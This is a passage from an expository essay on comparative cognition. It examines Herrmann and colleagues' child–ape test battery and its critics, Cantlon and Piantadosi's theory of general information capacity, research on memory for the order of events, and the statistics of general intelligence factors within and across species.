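| Use a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 | 0 | chimpanzees |
| Choose a tool that works | 71 | 61 | 63 | 50 | children |
| **Social tasks** | | | | | |
| Copy a solution | 86 | 10 | 7 | 0 | children |
| Follow pointing and similar cues | 84 | 63 | 65 | 50 | children |
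| Point to the cup with a reward | 72 | 74 | 73 | 50 | neither |
| Take account of where a person is looking | 59 | 34 | 26 | 0 | children |
| Follow a person's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 | 10 | children |
| Work out what a person is trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 | 50 | children |

On average, children and chimpanzees both scored about 68% on the physical tasks, and orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, children scored about 74%, chimpanzees 36% and orangutans 33%. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results did not support the general intelligence hypothesis and strongly supported their own.

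Differences in boldness do not seem to explain the children's lead. The children were shyer or less interested in new objects and people than the apes were, and boldness was unrelated to social scores in any of the species. The children were better at resisting impulsive choices. In all three species, individuals with more self-control did better on the physical tasks but not on the social ones.

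### How the averages hide the pattern

The average physical scores were equal partly because children and chimpanzees led on different tasks, and these leads happened to offset each other. Children were ahead on four of the ten tasks, chimpanzees were ahead on three, and the other three showed no clear difference. The chimpanzees' largest lead was in reaching for a reward with a stick, which each subject tried only once. Without that trial, the average physical score would be about 73% for children and 67% for chimpanzees.

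One task also strongly affects the social average. Herrmann and colleagues grouped the six social tasks into three sets and weighted the sets equally. Copying a solution is a set of its own, so its three trials account for a third of the score. Without that task, the children's lead over chimpanzees shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20, which is still substantial but no longer suggests that children are twice as good.

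Guessing also makes the physical and social scores hard to compare, because a subject could succeed by guessing on nine of the ten physical tasks but on no more than half of the social ones. Suppose a child knows the answer to 80% of problems and a chimpanzee knows 40%. If they guess between two cups whenever they don't know, they will score 90% and 70%. If guessing is impossible, they will score 80% and 40%, so the same difference in ability will look twice as large.

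We can roughly correct for this by assuming that subjects either know the answer or guess. On the rattling cups, children would then know the answer 70% of the time and chimpanzees 22%, a difference of 48 points. For following cues such as pointing, the figures are 68% and 26%, a difference of 42 points. So at least one physical task shows as large a human advantage as some social tasks.

Herrmann and colleagues also noticed that children did better than apes on every task about causes except the one with the stick. The researchers therefore acknowledged that the distinctively human ability might be understanding hidden causes in general. A thought and a reward inside a cup are both invisible causes of something observable. They suggested that this ability could still have evolved for understanding other people before humans applied it to objects. But if it does cover hidden causes in general,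 the mechanism that toddlers now use is no longer specific to the social domain.

### Human testers and human upbringing

All the experimenters were human. The primatologist Frans de Waal objected that this matters little in tasks with cups and sticks but a great deal in tasks that require reading another individual. *Fair Testing of Apes* (de Waal, 2007) points out that the children dealt with their own species, while the apes dealt with a stranger of another species. De Waal, Boesch and colleagues (2008) then challenged the study in *Comparing social skills of children and apes*, a letter to *Science*, which had published the study.

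De Waal argues that chimpanzees are impressive at learning from one another. In one experiment from his research centre, researchers taught one female in each of two groups a different way to get food out of the same device, and most of the others in each group adopted their own female's method. This suggests that a score of 10% for copying a human badly underestimates how well chimpanzees learn socially. Tomasello (2018), a member of Herrmann's team, also reports that later research required him to soften his earlier conclusion about tool use, which was that children copy a demonstrator's actions while chimpanzees only try to reproduce the result.

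Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated the objection and replied that in earlier studies with the same social tasks, it had made no significant difference whether the other individual was a human or an ape. They also mentioned that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, and took this as a sign that the social tasks measure skills for living in human culture. But the dog result also supports de Waal's complaint. People have bred dogs to pay attention to people, so a test on which dogs beat chimpanzees may mainly measure that attention.

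Upbringing is as serious a problem as the species of the tester. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) lists nine studies, including Herrmann's, that claimed a human advantage in social understanding. In all nine, the apes and the children differed in their surroundings and in their experience with the kind of task, as well as in species. The children in Herrmann's study had grown up with people who point at things and hand things over all day. They had also been using language for about a year, which gave them a lot of practice at working out what people mean. The sanctuary apes had human carers but did not grow up in anything like a human family.

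Apes with more human company do better on these tests. Leavens and colleagues re-examined a study in which children were much better than apes at using a pointing gesture to find a hidden object. Two of the apes, an orangutan called Chantek and a chimpanzee called Erika, had grown up among humans and did about as well as the children. Leavens and colleagues also cite an experiment that they think refutes Herrmann's claim about communication. In it, a few apes from a home rich in human communication did better than apes from ordinary zoos and laboratories, and scored close to children aged two and a half.

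Apes may understand more about what people know than the 2007 tests could show. In 2025, Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye reported an experiment with three bonobos, including Kanzi, famous for communicating with symbols. Someone hid a treat under one of several cups while the bonobo's human partner either watched or could not see. The bonobos pointed to the right cup sooner and more often when their partner did not know where the treat was. The sample was small and the animals were unusual, but the experiment shows that at least some apes can adjust their communication to another individual's ignorance.

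Even apes that people raise at home fall well short of humans. But the gap between apes and children on Herrmann's social tests combines an inherited difference with the effects of upbringing and of the tester's species, and the study cannot separate them.

### Monkeys, lemurs and ravens

If the battery measures the abilities its task names suggest, we would expect apes, which have larger brains, to do better than monkeys. Schmitt and colleagues gave the tests to 13 long-tailed macaques and 5 olive baboons. The chimpanzees did better than the macaques only on spatial and causal tasks, and the difference on causal tasks came almost entirely from the stick task, which no monkey solved. On the tasks meant to measure understanding of other minds, macaques scored higher than chimpanzees and orangutans.

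In *The lemur baseline*, Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020) tested lemurs, whose branch split from the ancestors of monkeys and apes about 60 million years ago. Overall, the lemurs did worse than the apes on the physical tasks but scored similarly on the social ones.

| Species | Work out what a person is trying to do (%) | Copy a solution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human children | 85 | 86 |
| Chimpanzees | 59 | 10 |
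| Orangutans | 56 | 7 |
| Olive baboons | 82 | 7 |
| Long-tailed macaques | 62 | 0 |
| Ring-tailed lemurs | 84 | 0 |
| Ruffed lemurs | 79 | 0 |
| Grey mouse lemurs | 71 | 0 |

Mouse lemurs seemed better than chimpanzees at understanding human intentions, even though they forage alone and a chimpanzee's brain is more than 200 times as large as theirs. A simpler explanation is that they didn't need to understand intentions, because the experimenter kept reaching for the cup with the reward and an animal could succeed by choosing the cup nearest to her hand. Schmitt and colleagues likewise point out that following someone's gaze may be a simple reflex. If animals can pass these tasks without thinking about minds, children can too, so their higher scores on these tasks are weak evidence that humans have a special ability to understand minds.

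The copying test, by contrast, was so difficult for every species except humans that it cannot distinguish between the other species. Monkeys may have failed because they had to learn from a human or because the tube was hard to handle. Ring-tailed and ruffed lemurs have learned socially in other experiments.

Brain size did not predict most of the monkey and lemur scores, and some researchers take this as evidence against general intelligence. But a test that is too easy or too hard cannot detect a difference in general ability. Fichtel and colleagues add that an animal that picks one of two cups at random still gets a treat half the time, so it has little reason to try. On the spatial tasks, where scores varied, the larger-brained species generally did better.

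Ravens are even more distantly related to humans, since the lines leading to birds and mammals separated about 300 million years ago. Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, adapted the battery so that birds could answer with their beaks. They tested eight young ravens at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months, though one took part only in the first round. The ravens did as well at four months as they did later. Their scores were close to those of the adult apes on everything except the spatial tasks, and they were about equally good at social and physical tasks.

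Pika and colleagues see this as a sign of general intelligence in ravens, but it may also show how much the tester matters. The ravens were tested by the two people who had raised them by hand. Four species of parrot, which have a reputation for intelligence, performed no better than chance on any part of the battery. Their testers had not raised them, and some were strangers. The ravens and parrots differed in species as well as upbringing, so the comparison doesn't prove that the relationship with the tester made the difference. If it did, such a relationship could also explain much of the difference between sanctuary apes and children. Pika and colleagues also cite a reanalysis of the chimpanzees' and children's scores that did not support the original division into social and physical abilities.

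### Toddlers and older apes

The children in the 2007 study were two and a half years old. The chimpanzees were between 3 and 21, with an average age of 10, and the orangutans averaged 6, so most of the apes were much closer to adulthood than the children. A toddler who equals a ten-year-old chimpanzee on physical tasks may soon be far ahead, so their equal scores do not show that human physical reasoning is no better than that of apes.

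*Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber, 2014) compared children aged two to four with chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages. At two, they did about equally well on physical tasks. By four, the children had moved ahead, while the apes had stayed at the level of two-year-olds. On social tasks, the children were already ahead at two, and their lead grew. The testers were human here as well, and most of the apes were orphans in sanctuaries, so the size of the social gap remains uncertain. In The World's *Research finds our social skills may be defining difference between humans, apes* (2013), Amanda Seed raised a similar concern about a comparison in which chimpanzees and bonobos always had to learn from a human.

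The general advantage that Herrmann and colleagues did not find at two and a half therefore appears somewhat later. The cultural intelligence hypothesis can explain this, because children with better social skills would learn more about the physical world from other people. But a larger general capacity could produce the same result if it took several years to develop and social tasks used it first. Separating these explanations would require children who had little chance to learn from anyone, and nobody can ethically run that experiment.

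## One enlarged capacity as the explanation

Cantlon and Piantadosi's explanation of children's growing lead over apes starts from humans' greater information capacity, not from social skills. They attribute this capacity to genetic changes that packed more neurons into the cortex without adding any new kind of mental mechanism.

They argue that improving one part of the mind would achieve little on its own. Someone who became better at reading other people's intentions would gain little if they could not remember what they noticed. They also object to silver bullet theories, which treat one ability as decisive. Children have to learn language, mathematics and logic, and the youngest have none of them. Human skills also need such different kinds of mental work that an adaptation for grammar would hardly explain toolmaking. And researchers disagree about which ability is decisive, usually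 choosing the one they study.

Cantlon and Piantadosi derive three predictions from their theory. Animals should show partial success in every ability that people have called uniquely human. Humans should outperform other animals even on simple tests of learning and memory. A small increase in capacity should sometimes make a large difference to what a learner can do.

### Partial success in animals

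Copying is a simple example of partial success. Researchers showed animals and children aged three or four how to open a puzzle box. Some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned solutions with one or two stages, but only the children learned the three-stage ones. Tool use is similar. Chimpanzees use about 20 different tools, but animals seldom use one tool to make another.

In 2008, Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli proposed that humans differ from other animals because they can reason about relations between relations. Seeing that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse, for example, requires comparing two relations. Such reasoning would help with tools, people and mathematics, so the proposal is better described as a single cause with a domain-general result. Cantlon and Piantadosi instead classify it as a domain-specific theory.

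In a common test, participants see two identical shapes and choose between another identical pair and a pair that differs. Neither pair includes the original shape, so participants can match only the relation "same". Apes and children under five often fail. Young children do better if they know a word for the relation, as do chimpanzees that have learned a token for it. Crows have passed without such training. Cantlon and Piantadosi conclude that the ability is not uniquely human and that symbols help because they compress a relation into a smaller unit. A defender of Penn's proposal could reply that a chimpanzee with tokens replaces each pair with a token and checks whether the tokens match, rather than comparing relations.

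Young children may not lack memory capacity here either. Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, describe research in which four-year-olds passed this test after practising a simpler matching game, without spoken instructions. The practice can hardly have enlarged their memories, but it probably taught them to stop looking for matching objects.

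### Recursion in people, monkeys and crows

Other theorists think the decisive ability was recursion, which places a structure inside another of the same kind. For example, "it is raining" can become part of "Mary thinks that it is raining". Grammar sets no limit on the number of layers, but most people struggle with "the dog the cat the rat bit chased ran away", in which a rat bit a cat, the cat chased a dog, and the dog ran away. Memory therefore limits how far people can use recursion, whether or not they have a special adaptation for it.

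A later version of the proposal reduces recursion to one operation that joins two elements into a unit. In "Wendy ate marshmallows", it joins "ate" and "marshmallows", then joins the result with "Wendy". Some supporters think a single mutation produced this operation. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that linguists dispute whether simple sentences have this two-part structure, and whether any grammatical constraints are innate.

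They also point to a bonobo and a child who had similar experience of language from the age of three months. Over nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 morphemes, the smallest meaningful units of language, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. Yet the bonobo understood much longer sentences and could tell a request to put water in the coke from a request to put coke in the water. It had particular trouble with requests that named two objects, such as "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly". This looks more like a shortage of memory than a lack of grammar, but that does not easily explain why the bonobo rarely put two words together when it could follow a whole sentence.

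In 2020, Stephen Ferrigno, Cantlon, Piantadosi and a colleague tested recursion without language. They taught sequences of symbols to American adults and children, Indigenous Amazonian adults, and macaques, then gave them new combinations to put in order. All the human groups tended to nest the symbols, like brackets inside brackets. The macaques did so only after extra training. Children with better working memory were more likely to nest them, as the capacity theory predicts.

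Two crows later did at least as well as the macaques. *Sequences and animal intelligence* (Lind and Jon-And, 2025) describes how the crows first learned to peck four symbols on a screen in a nested order. When shown other brackets, they produced nested orders such as [ ( ) ] more often than crossed ones such as [ ( ] ). The experimenters concluded that crows can use recursion.

Arnaud Rey and Joël Fagot proposed a simpler explanation. The closing brackets always had a box around them and never came first, so the crows could learn to avoid boxed symbols at the start and peck the two opening brackets first. They had also learned which closing bracket follows each opening one. A crow that pecked [ and then ( would next peck ) and have only ] left. These two habits would produce a nested sequence without any understanding of nesting. Cantlon and Piantadosi say the macaques did the same task,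 so the same doubt may apply to them.

Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues propose that only humans can encode patterns as short mental programs made of symbols, an ability that would help with geometry and music as well as language. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that nobody knows whether other animals lack the programs or just the memory to use them.

### How a longer memory reveals a rule

To show how much memory matters, Cantlon and Piantadosi use a computer model that learns rules. The model looks for the shortest program that produces the sequence it is given. If that program is shorter than the sequence, the model has found a pattern and can continue it. Otherwise, the program is no improvement on memorizing the sequence.

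In a simplified version, a learner has two instructions. "Pair" joins two things, and "repeat" produces something a given number of times. Each letter, number and instruction in a program counts as one unit.

| Sequence | Items | Program | Units | Is the rule shorter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aaa | 3 | repeat a 3 | 3 | no |
| aaaa | 4 | repeat a 4 | 3 | yes |
| abab | 4 | repeat (pair a b) 2 | 5 | no |
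| ababab | 6 | repeat (pair a b) 3 | 5 | yes |
| abbabb | 6 | repeat (pair a (pair b b)) 2 | 7 | no |
| abbabbabb | 9 | repeat (pair a (pair b b)) 3 | 7 | yes |

A learner that can remember only three items has no reason to adopt any of these rules. With four items it can discover that one letter repeats, but it needs six for the alternating pattern and more than six for the last. In Cantlon and Piantadosi's fuller model, hardly any rules are shorter than the data they describe until memory exceeds four or five items. Below that, even an ideal learner would find little structure in the world. A slightly larger memory could therefore make a whole class of rules learnable.

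The threshold also depends on the learner's instructions. If our learner had a third instruction, "alternate", it could describe ababa as "alternate a b 5", which is four units for five items. It would discover the alternating pattern one item earlier, with no increase in memory. Cantlon and Piantadosi give their model a large set of instructions, including repetition, alternation, reversal and recursion, and vary the amount of data it can use. They show that a short memory would keep any learner from discovering some rules. But they assume the learner already has the instructions, and Dehaene proposes that other animals may not have them.

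Learners also usually see more than one example. *Budgerigars show limited learning in a visual XYX/XXY sequence task* describes a well-known experiment in which seven-month-old babies heard three-syllable strings with patterns such as "ga ti ga", then recognised the same pattern in new syllables. A single string that short gives a learner no reason to look for a rule, but when there are dozens, "the third syllable repeats the first" is much shorter than a list of them all. The rules a learner can discover therefore depend partly on long-term memory and on comparing examples, as well as on how many items it can hold in mind at once.

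Cantlon and Piantadosi also appeal to theorems from computer science. A machine with a fixed number of memory states can check that a string has some a's followed by some b's, but it can't check that there are equally many of each in strings of every length, because it eventually runs out of states. A machine whose memory grows fast enough with the length of the string can do this, so here more memory brings a new kind of ability. But ape and human brains both have a fixed memory. Going from four items to eight lets a mind count further, but it would still fail on long enough strings. Writing comes closer to what the theorems describe, because people can add paper as a problem grows.

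Children provide some evidence that does not depend on idealized machines. Between the ages of three and five, they start to pass false belief tests, which check whether they understand that someone can believe something untrue. Their performance on relational tasks that do not involve minds accounts for 80% of the age-related variation in their false belief scores. This fits the idea that a general capacity limits both skills, but other things that grow during these years, such as vocabulary, could also explain why the two improve together.

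### Learning speed and memory

The prediction about simple tasks has the most direct evidence. In an oddity task, an animal sees three objects, two of them alike, and finds food under the odd one. The objects keep changing, so the animal has to learn a rule that applies to any objects. Any species is unlikely to have evolved specifically for this task, so a human advantage on it would be hard to explain by an adaptation for grammar or social life.

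| Group | Average trials to reach 90% correct | Compared with chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 3,508 | 1.6 times as many |
| Chimpanzees | 2,208 | – |
| Children aged 3 to 5 | 203 | about one eleventh |
| Children aged 6 | 96 | one twenty-third |

Cantlon and Piantadosi put the younger children's figure at one fifth of the chimpanzees', but by their own numbers it is about one eleventh. Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800 trials.

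These numbers are less reliable than they look. The animal experiment, from 1966, had only three animals of each species, and the results for monkeys and chimpanzees overlapped. The numbers also depend on the procedure. Thomas and Frost (1983) report a different oddity task on which apes needed only 530 to 640 trials and monkeys 940 to 2,060. The apes did better both times, but the size of a species difference in trials means little outside a particular experiment.

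The average number of trials children take to reach 90% also leaves out those who never reach it, and there can be many of them. Payne (1972), in *A Developmental Analysis of the Comparative Difficulty Level of Oddity and Two-choice*, reviews a study in which only 16.7% of children under five solved an oddity task. They had at most 54 trials, so some might have learned it with more time. But in another study Payne reviews, only 64% of six-year-olds learned the task.

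It is also unclear what the children who failed were missing. In *Children's Performance on “Animal Tests” of Oddity*, Overman, Bachevalier and colleagues (1996) found that children up to about six did worse on the oddity task than older children, who did as well as adults. Once told the rule, the younger children quickly mastered the task, so they evidently had enough memory to apply it. Children can also solve a related task at three or four, in which they see one object and later have to choose a new one instead. That task requires memory, whereas all the objects in the oddity task are in plain view, so a limit on how much children can remember would not explain why the oddity task is harder.

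Other experiments test memory more directly. People can learn more than 2,500 new images in about five hours. Pigeons needed 700 sessions to learn 1,000, and baboons took three to five years to learn between 3,500 and 5,000. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite an estimate that human memory holds 50 times as much as a baboon's. When people and baboons had to tap a series of locations in order, baboons consistently did better than chance with three or four locations, and people did so with up to six.

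Eyesight and motivation could account for part of these large differences. Thomas (1980) argues in *Evolution of Intelligence* that numerical comparisons between species always confound intellectual abilities with other abilities.

### Memory for the order of events

Some researchers agree that memory sets humans apart but think the difference is in how it works. Stefano Ghirlanda, Johan Lind and Magnus Enquist argued in 2017 that animals do not accurately store the order of events. In their account, each event leaves a memory trace that fades. If an animal sees a green light and then a red one, the red trace is stronger, which gives the animal a rough idea of the order.

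Lind and Jon-And illustrate this with zebra finches. The birds had learned to respond to the sound patterns ABA and BAB, but not to AAB, ABB, BAA or BBA. They then mostly ignored ABBA and responded to ABAB, the opposite of what they would have done if they had learned the rule "first and last are the same". Fading traces explain this because the latest sounds count most. ABBA ends in BBA, which the finches had learned to ignore, and ABAB ends in BAB, which they had learned to respond to. According to *Sequence representation as an early step in the evolution of language*, the same model accounts well for more than 100 experiments with mammals and birds.

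Apes seem to have the same difficulty. In *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, five people learned to tell sequences apart, averaging 79% correct after about 22 trials. Reindl and colleagues report that bonobos had not learned to tell two-item sequences apart after 2,400 trials.

If only humans remember the order of events accurately, one qualitative change could have improved language, planning and toolmaking together. This theory and the capacity theory could therefore both explain much of the same evidence. Lind and Jon-And also explain why a longer memory could be a disadvantage. An animal that can distinguish 10 events and remembers only the latest one has 10 situations to learn about. If it remembers the last three in order, it has 1,000. Many of these may never occur, but a longer memory will still slow learning unless the animal can tell what to ignore. Cantlon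 and Piantadosi expect greater capacity to speed up learning, so they need to explain why a larger memory wouldn't slow it down.

Researchers also disagree about how long different species remember things. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite an experiment in which pigeons forgot about three times as fast as monkeys, and monkeys three times as fast as people, which fits the gradual increase they expect. But *One Biology and the Status of Humans* cites a review of many experiments with mammals, birds and bees, which found that monkeys and apes did not remember for longer than other animals. If humans are far ahead and all other species are about equal, the difference looks more like a jump than a gradual increase.

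*Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* (2025) points out that the fading-trace model leaves it unclear why animals keep improving over hundreds of trials, since the difference between two traces is available after the first few. The paper instead considers whether humans and animals share the same mechanism for grouping events into chunks, tuned differently in each.

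Reindl and colleagues suspect that the experiments exaggerate the difference. In most of them, the order of the stimuli has no meaning. A bonobo might have to press one button after blue then yellow, and another after yellow then blue. People soon suspect that order matters because they have used recipes, songs and instructions all their lives, whereas a bonobo has no such experience to draw on.

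To test this, Reindl's team made the order matter physically. An experimenter dropped two things into an upright tube on top of a box. If a paper towel went in first, it blocked the tube and caught the reward that followed. In any other sequence, no reward stayed in the tube. Participants then chose either the tube or a smaller prize. In one condition, the experimenter emptied the tube, so participants could see why the order mattered. In the other, she opened a separate box that held a reward after the same sequences.

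| Percentage correct | Tube emptied | Separate box opened |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 81 | 69 |
| Children aged 3 to 11 | 78 | 52 |

With the separate box, children's scores did not improve between the ages of three and ten. At 11, they finally did as well as children who saw the tube emptied. Most children from the age of four could handle the same two-step sequence when it made physical sense, so we can't conclude from the poor scores with the separate box that they couldn't remember two steps.

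One chimpanzee, Masindi, passed the version with the tube after 324 trials, far sooner than the bonobos gave any sign of learning theirs. She was the only one of five to pass, and the two experiments differed in many ways. People still learned far faster than she did. Reindl and colleagues name greater general capacity as one possible explanation, alongside better memory for order and a stronger inclination to look for patterns. They say researchers still need to test these explanations against one another.

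### Whether evidence could refute the capacity theory

Information capacity is hard to measure. Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest estimating it from how fast a person or animal responds, how fast it learns, how many mistakes it still makes once it has stopped improving, and how well it predicts the next item in a pattern. They accept that social events and objects, for example, may demand different amounts of capacity. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If humans were ahead only on social tasks, a defender of the theory could say that social information needs more capacity.

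The prediction of partial success is also easy to satisfy. Cartmill (2023), in *Overcoming bias in the comparison of human language and animal communication*, observes that whenever someone proposes a property that sets human language apart, researchers find some version of it in animals, often a weaker one. The capacity theory predicts this, but so does any theory in which a specialized adaptation improved something apes already had.

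A human lead on nearly every task does not show that there was one cause. Laland and Seed think several abilities changed and strengthened one another, which could produce the same lead. Cantlon and Piantadosi object that such a theory can explain any new finding, as can a theory that adds a separate module for every success on the Wason task. They also say that combining existing theories this way is contradictory, because according to each of them humans are ordinary outside one domain. But someone can accept that both grammar and social understanding evolved without accepting that either was enough by itself to explain the human lead.

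The capacity theory has a possible explanation for why toddlers and chimpanzees scored evenly on physical tasks. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite the view that apes can do anything a child can do until about age three, when children's greater capacity begins to show. But the same toddlers were already ahead on social tasks. Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest that learning from others takes more capacity because the learner cannot choose the pace. That might explain why apes rarely copied a solution, but not why they did worse at following a person's gaze, which takes very little memory. To explain that result, the theory has to be combined with an effect of the apes' upbringing, an effect of the human testers, or a specialized social adaptation.

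Training creates another problem, because it can raise measured capacity without changing anything inherited. *Representational recoding and capacity limits* describes effective memory capacity with a simple formula:

$$C \propto K \cdot I$$

C is effective capacity, K is the number of units a mind can hold at once, and I is the average amount of information in each unit. Suppose you can hold four units and want to remember a string of 0s and 1s. If you store each digit separately, you can remember four digits. If you learn a name for each possible group of three digits, such as "five" for 101, you can remember 12, so C triples while K stays the same.

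People do this constantly with words, numbers and familiar routines, most of which they learned from others. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that this makes species hard to compare and that learning language increases a child's capacity. So the memory gap between an adult human and a baboon reflects both what humans inherit and years of cultural training, and the experiments do not show how much is due to each.

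*Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* measured the information in sign sequences made in Central Europe more than 40,000 years ago. Producing them took roughly as much information capacity as producing the earliest form of protocuneiform, a Mesopotamian forerunner of writing, but clearly less than producing its later forms. Protocuneiform developed far too quickly for genetic change to explain the increase, so capacity in this sense depends on the sign system as well as on the brains that use it.

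A stricter test would separate memory from experience. Researchers could measure how many items each ape and child can hold in memory, using material that neither has names for, and then teach both groups rules that require holding two, three or four items. If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, apes and children with equal memory spans should learn the same rules, given comparable experience and enough practice. If the apes failed at rules that fit within their memory, greater capacity alone would not explain the difference.

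## General factors within and between species

If one capacity limits performance on many kinds of task, as Cantlon and Piantadosi propose, individuals and species with more of it should do better on all of them. Researchers look for this pattern using general factors, called g across individuals of one species and G across species. In 2017, Burkart and colleagues reviewed the animal evidence and concluded that it fits general intelligence better than independent specializations. More than two dozen commentaries appeared with the review, and several disputed whether a general factor can show that intelligence is general.

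### How to extract a general factor

Suppose we give four tests to a large group of chimpanzees and find a correlation of one third between every pair. A correlation of 1 would mean that two sets of scores rise in perfect step, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

| | Memory | Quantity | Tools | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Memory** | 1 | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| **Quantity** | ⅓ | 1 | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| **Tools** | ⅓ | ⅓ | 1 | ⅓ |
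| **Mazes** | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 1 |

A computer then calculates a weighted sum of the test scores, using the weights that make the sum capture as much as possible of the variation in all four tests. This sum is the first principal component, which many animal studies treat as g. A test's loading is its correlation with this component.

Here the correlations are all equal, so the weights are too, and the component is simply each chimpanzee's average score. In this special case, its share of the variance is the average of the sixteen numbers in the table:

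$$\frac{4 \times 1 + 12 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{16} = 50\%$$

Four uncorrelated tests would still give 25%, so the percentage means little unless we know the number of tests. It also depends on the method, since factor analysis in the strict sense counts only the variance that the tests share and would give 33% for the same table.

In humans, the first factor, g, typically accounts for about 40% of the variance in test scores. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that when a large sample of people take two different sets of varied tests, the two g factors correlate highly, so g is not a quirk of particular tests. The same article says the cause of the correlations is still unknown.

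A general factor also does not measure how broad any individual's abilities are. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* stresses that g is a feature of a population sample, and the same is true of general factors in AI benchmark scores. If everyone in a population had the same exceptional abilities, there would be no g, because g summarizes differences between individuals.

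### How g and G can come apart

Either factor can exist without the other, as the invented scores in this table illustrate. Each pair of numbers is one animal's scores on a memory test and a tool test.

| | Species 1 | Species 2 | Species 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **G without g** | (1, 1) (1, 3) (3, 1) (3, 3) | (5, 5) (5, 7) (7, 5) (7, 7) | (9, 9) (9, 11) (11, 9) (11, 11) |
| **g without G** | (1, 5) (2, 6) (3, 7) | (3, 3) (4, 4) (5, 5) | (5, 1) (6, 2) (7, 3) |

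In the first row, an animal that beats others of its species at memory is no more likely to beat them at tool use. But the species averages are (2, 2), (6, 6) and (10, 10), so a species that does well on one test does well on the other. This could happen if larger brains improved both abilities, while differences in memory and tool use within a species had unrelated causes.

In the second row, the animal with the best memory in each species is also the best with tools. The species averages are (2, 6), (4, 4) and (6, 2), so species with better memory are worse with tools. This could happen if poor health lowered both scores for some animals within each species, while different habitats favoured different skills.

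### The evidence within species

Mice provide the best evidence for g in animals. The standard tests include finding a way through a maze, telling odours apart and learning to fear a signal. The first factor usually accounts for 30 to 40% of the variance in scores. Mice with high g also do better on harder problems, such as working out what a new item means by elimination. Boldness does not seem to explain these results, because drugs that reduce anxiety made mice explore more but did not improve their scores. However, one study of 60 mice found no general factor.

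Results for chimpanzees are mixed. In 2010, Herrmann and colleagues reanalysed the chimpanzees' and children's scores from their test battery, leaving out the stick task, and found no single general factor in either species. The chimpanzees' scores formed two groups, one for spatial tasks and one that mixed physical and social tasks. The children's scores formed three, with physical and social tasks in separate groups. This fits the idea that children have distinct social skills. But g appears in almost every large set of human test scores, so its absence in the children is also reason to doubt that this analysis could have detected it in chimpanzees. Burkart and colleagues note that scores on some of the tasks hardly varied.

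Hopkins and colleagues (2014) gave 99 chimpanzees 13 tasks from a slightly modified version of the same battery and did find g. They estimated its heritability at about 53%, so genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation in g among these chimpanzees. The results were stable when they retested 86 of the animals two years later. However, a later analysis found that the tasks' loadings ranged from 0.05 to 0.61. The square of a loading is the share of a task's variance that the factor accounts for, so the factor accounted for 37% of the variance in the task with the highest loading and almost none in the task with the lowest.

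The factor also seemed to disappear when Hopkins's team used rotation, a common procedure that divides the same variance differently among several factors so that each test belongs mainly to one of them. Burkart and colleagues recommend unrotated factors for studies of g. But whenever all the correlations are positive, the first unrotated component has a positive loading on every test, so we cannot use it to determine whether a single ability underlies the scores.

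Studies of other species tend to be small. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* found g in cotton-top tamarins, a South American monkey, using 22 animals and 11 tasks. Two studies of wild birds, each using six tasks, reported a factor that accounted for 44% of the variance in 11 bowerbirds and one that accounted for 34% in 16 New Zealand robins. These percentages are similar to the human figure, but in samples this small, chance correlations among six unrelated tasks would typically give the first component a third of the variance or more. The correlations between individual tasks are also often weak. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* lists three earlier studies in which 6, 8 and 12 of the 15 correlations were below 0.25.

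Weak correlations don't prove that abilities are separate, because errors of measurement also weaken them:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

A test's reliability is how closely its scores agree when it is repeated. If two abilities have a true correlation of 0.6 but each test has a reliability of only 0.5, the observed correlation will be 0.3. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* points out that nobody had established how reliable the tasks in earlier ape studies were. It found stable abilities in apes, and the conditions in which the apes developed predicted those abilities.

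Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) argue in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* that pigeons have a general factor. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* finds a common factor in dogs but calls it "only a statistical construct" until other evidence supports a stronger interpretation.

A failure to find g is also hard to interpret. Burkart and colleagues suggest that experience can hide g by making individuals specialize. If one chimpanzee has spent years using tools and another solving puzzles, their scores on different tasks may not rise together even if both are good general learners. This is reasonable, but it lets believers in g explain away negative results. In a commentary on Burkart and colleagues' review, Ruben Arslan and colleagues observe that it names no species in which a large, well-designed search for g failed. Without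 such a case, we can't say which features of a species produce g.

### The evidence across species

Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006) combined results from nine kinds of laboratory experiment on 24 groups of primates. A single scale of ability, with great apes at the top, predicted 85% of the rankings.

Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) searched more than 4,000 articles for reports of five behaviours in 62 primate species: innovation, tool use, learning from others, deception and extracting hidden food. One factor accounted for 65% of the variance. Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014) used an expanded version of the data and found that one factor accounted for 62%. They also found that species differed most, and had evolved fastest, in the behaviours most closely related to this general factor, G.

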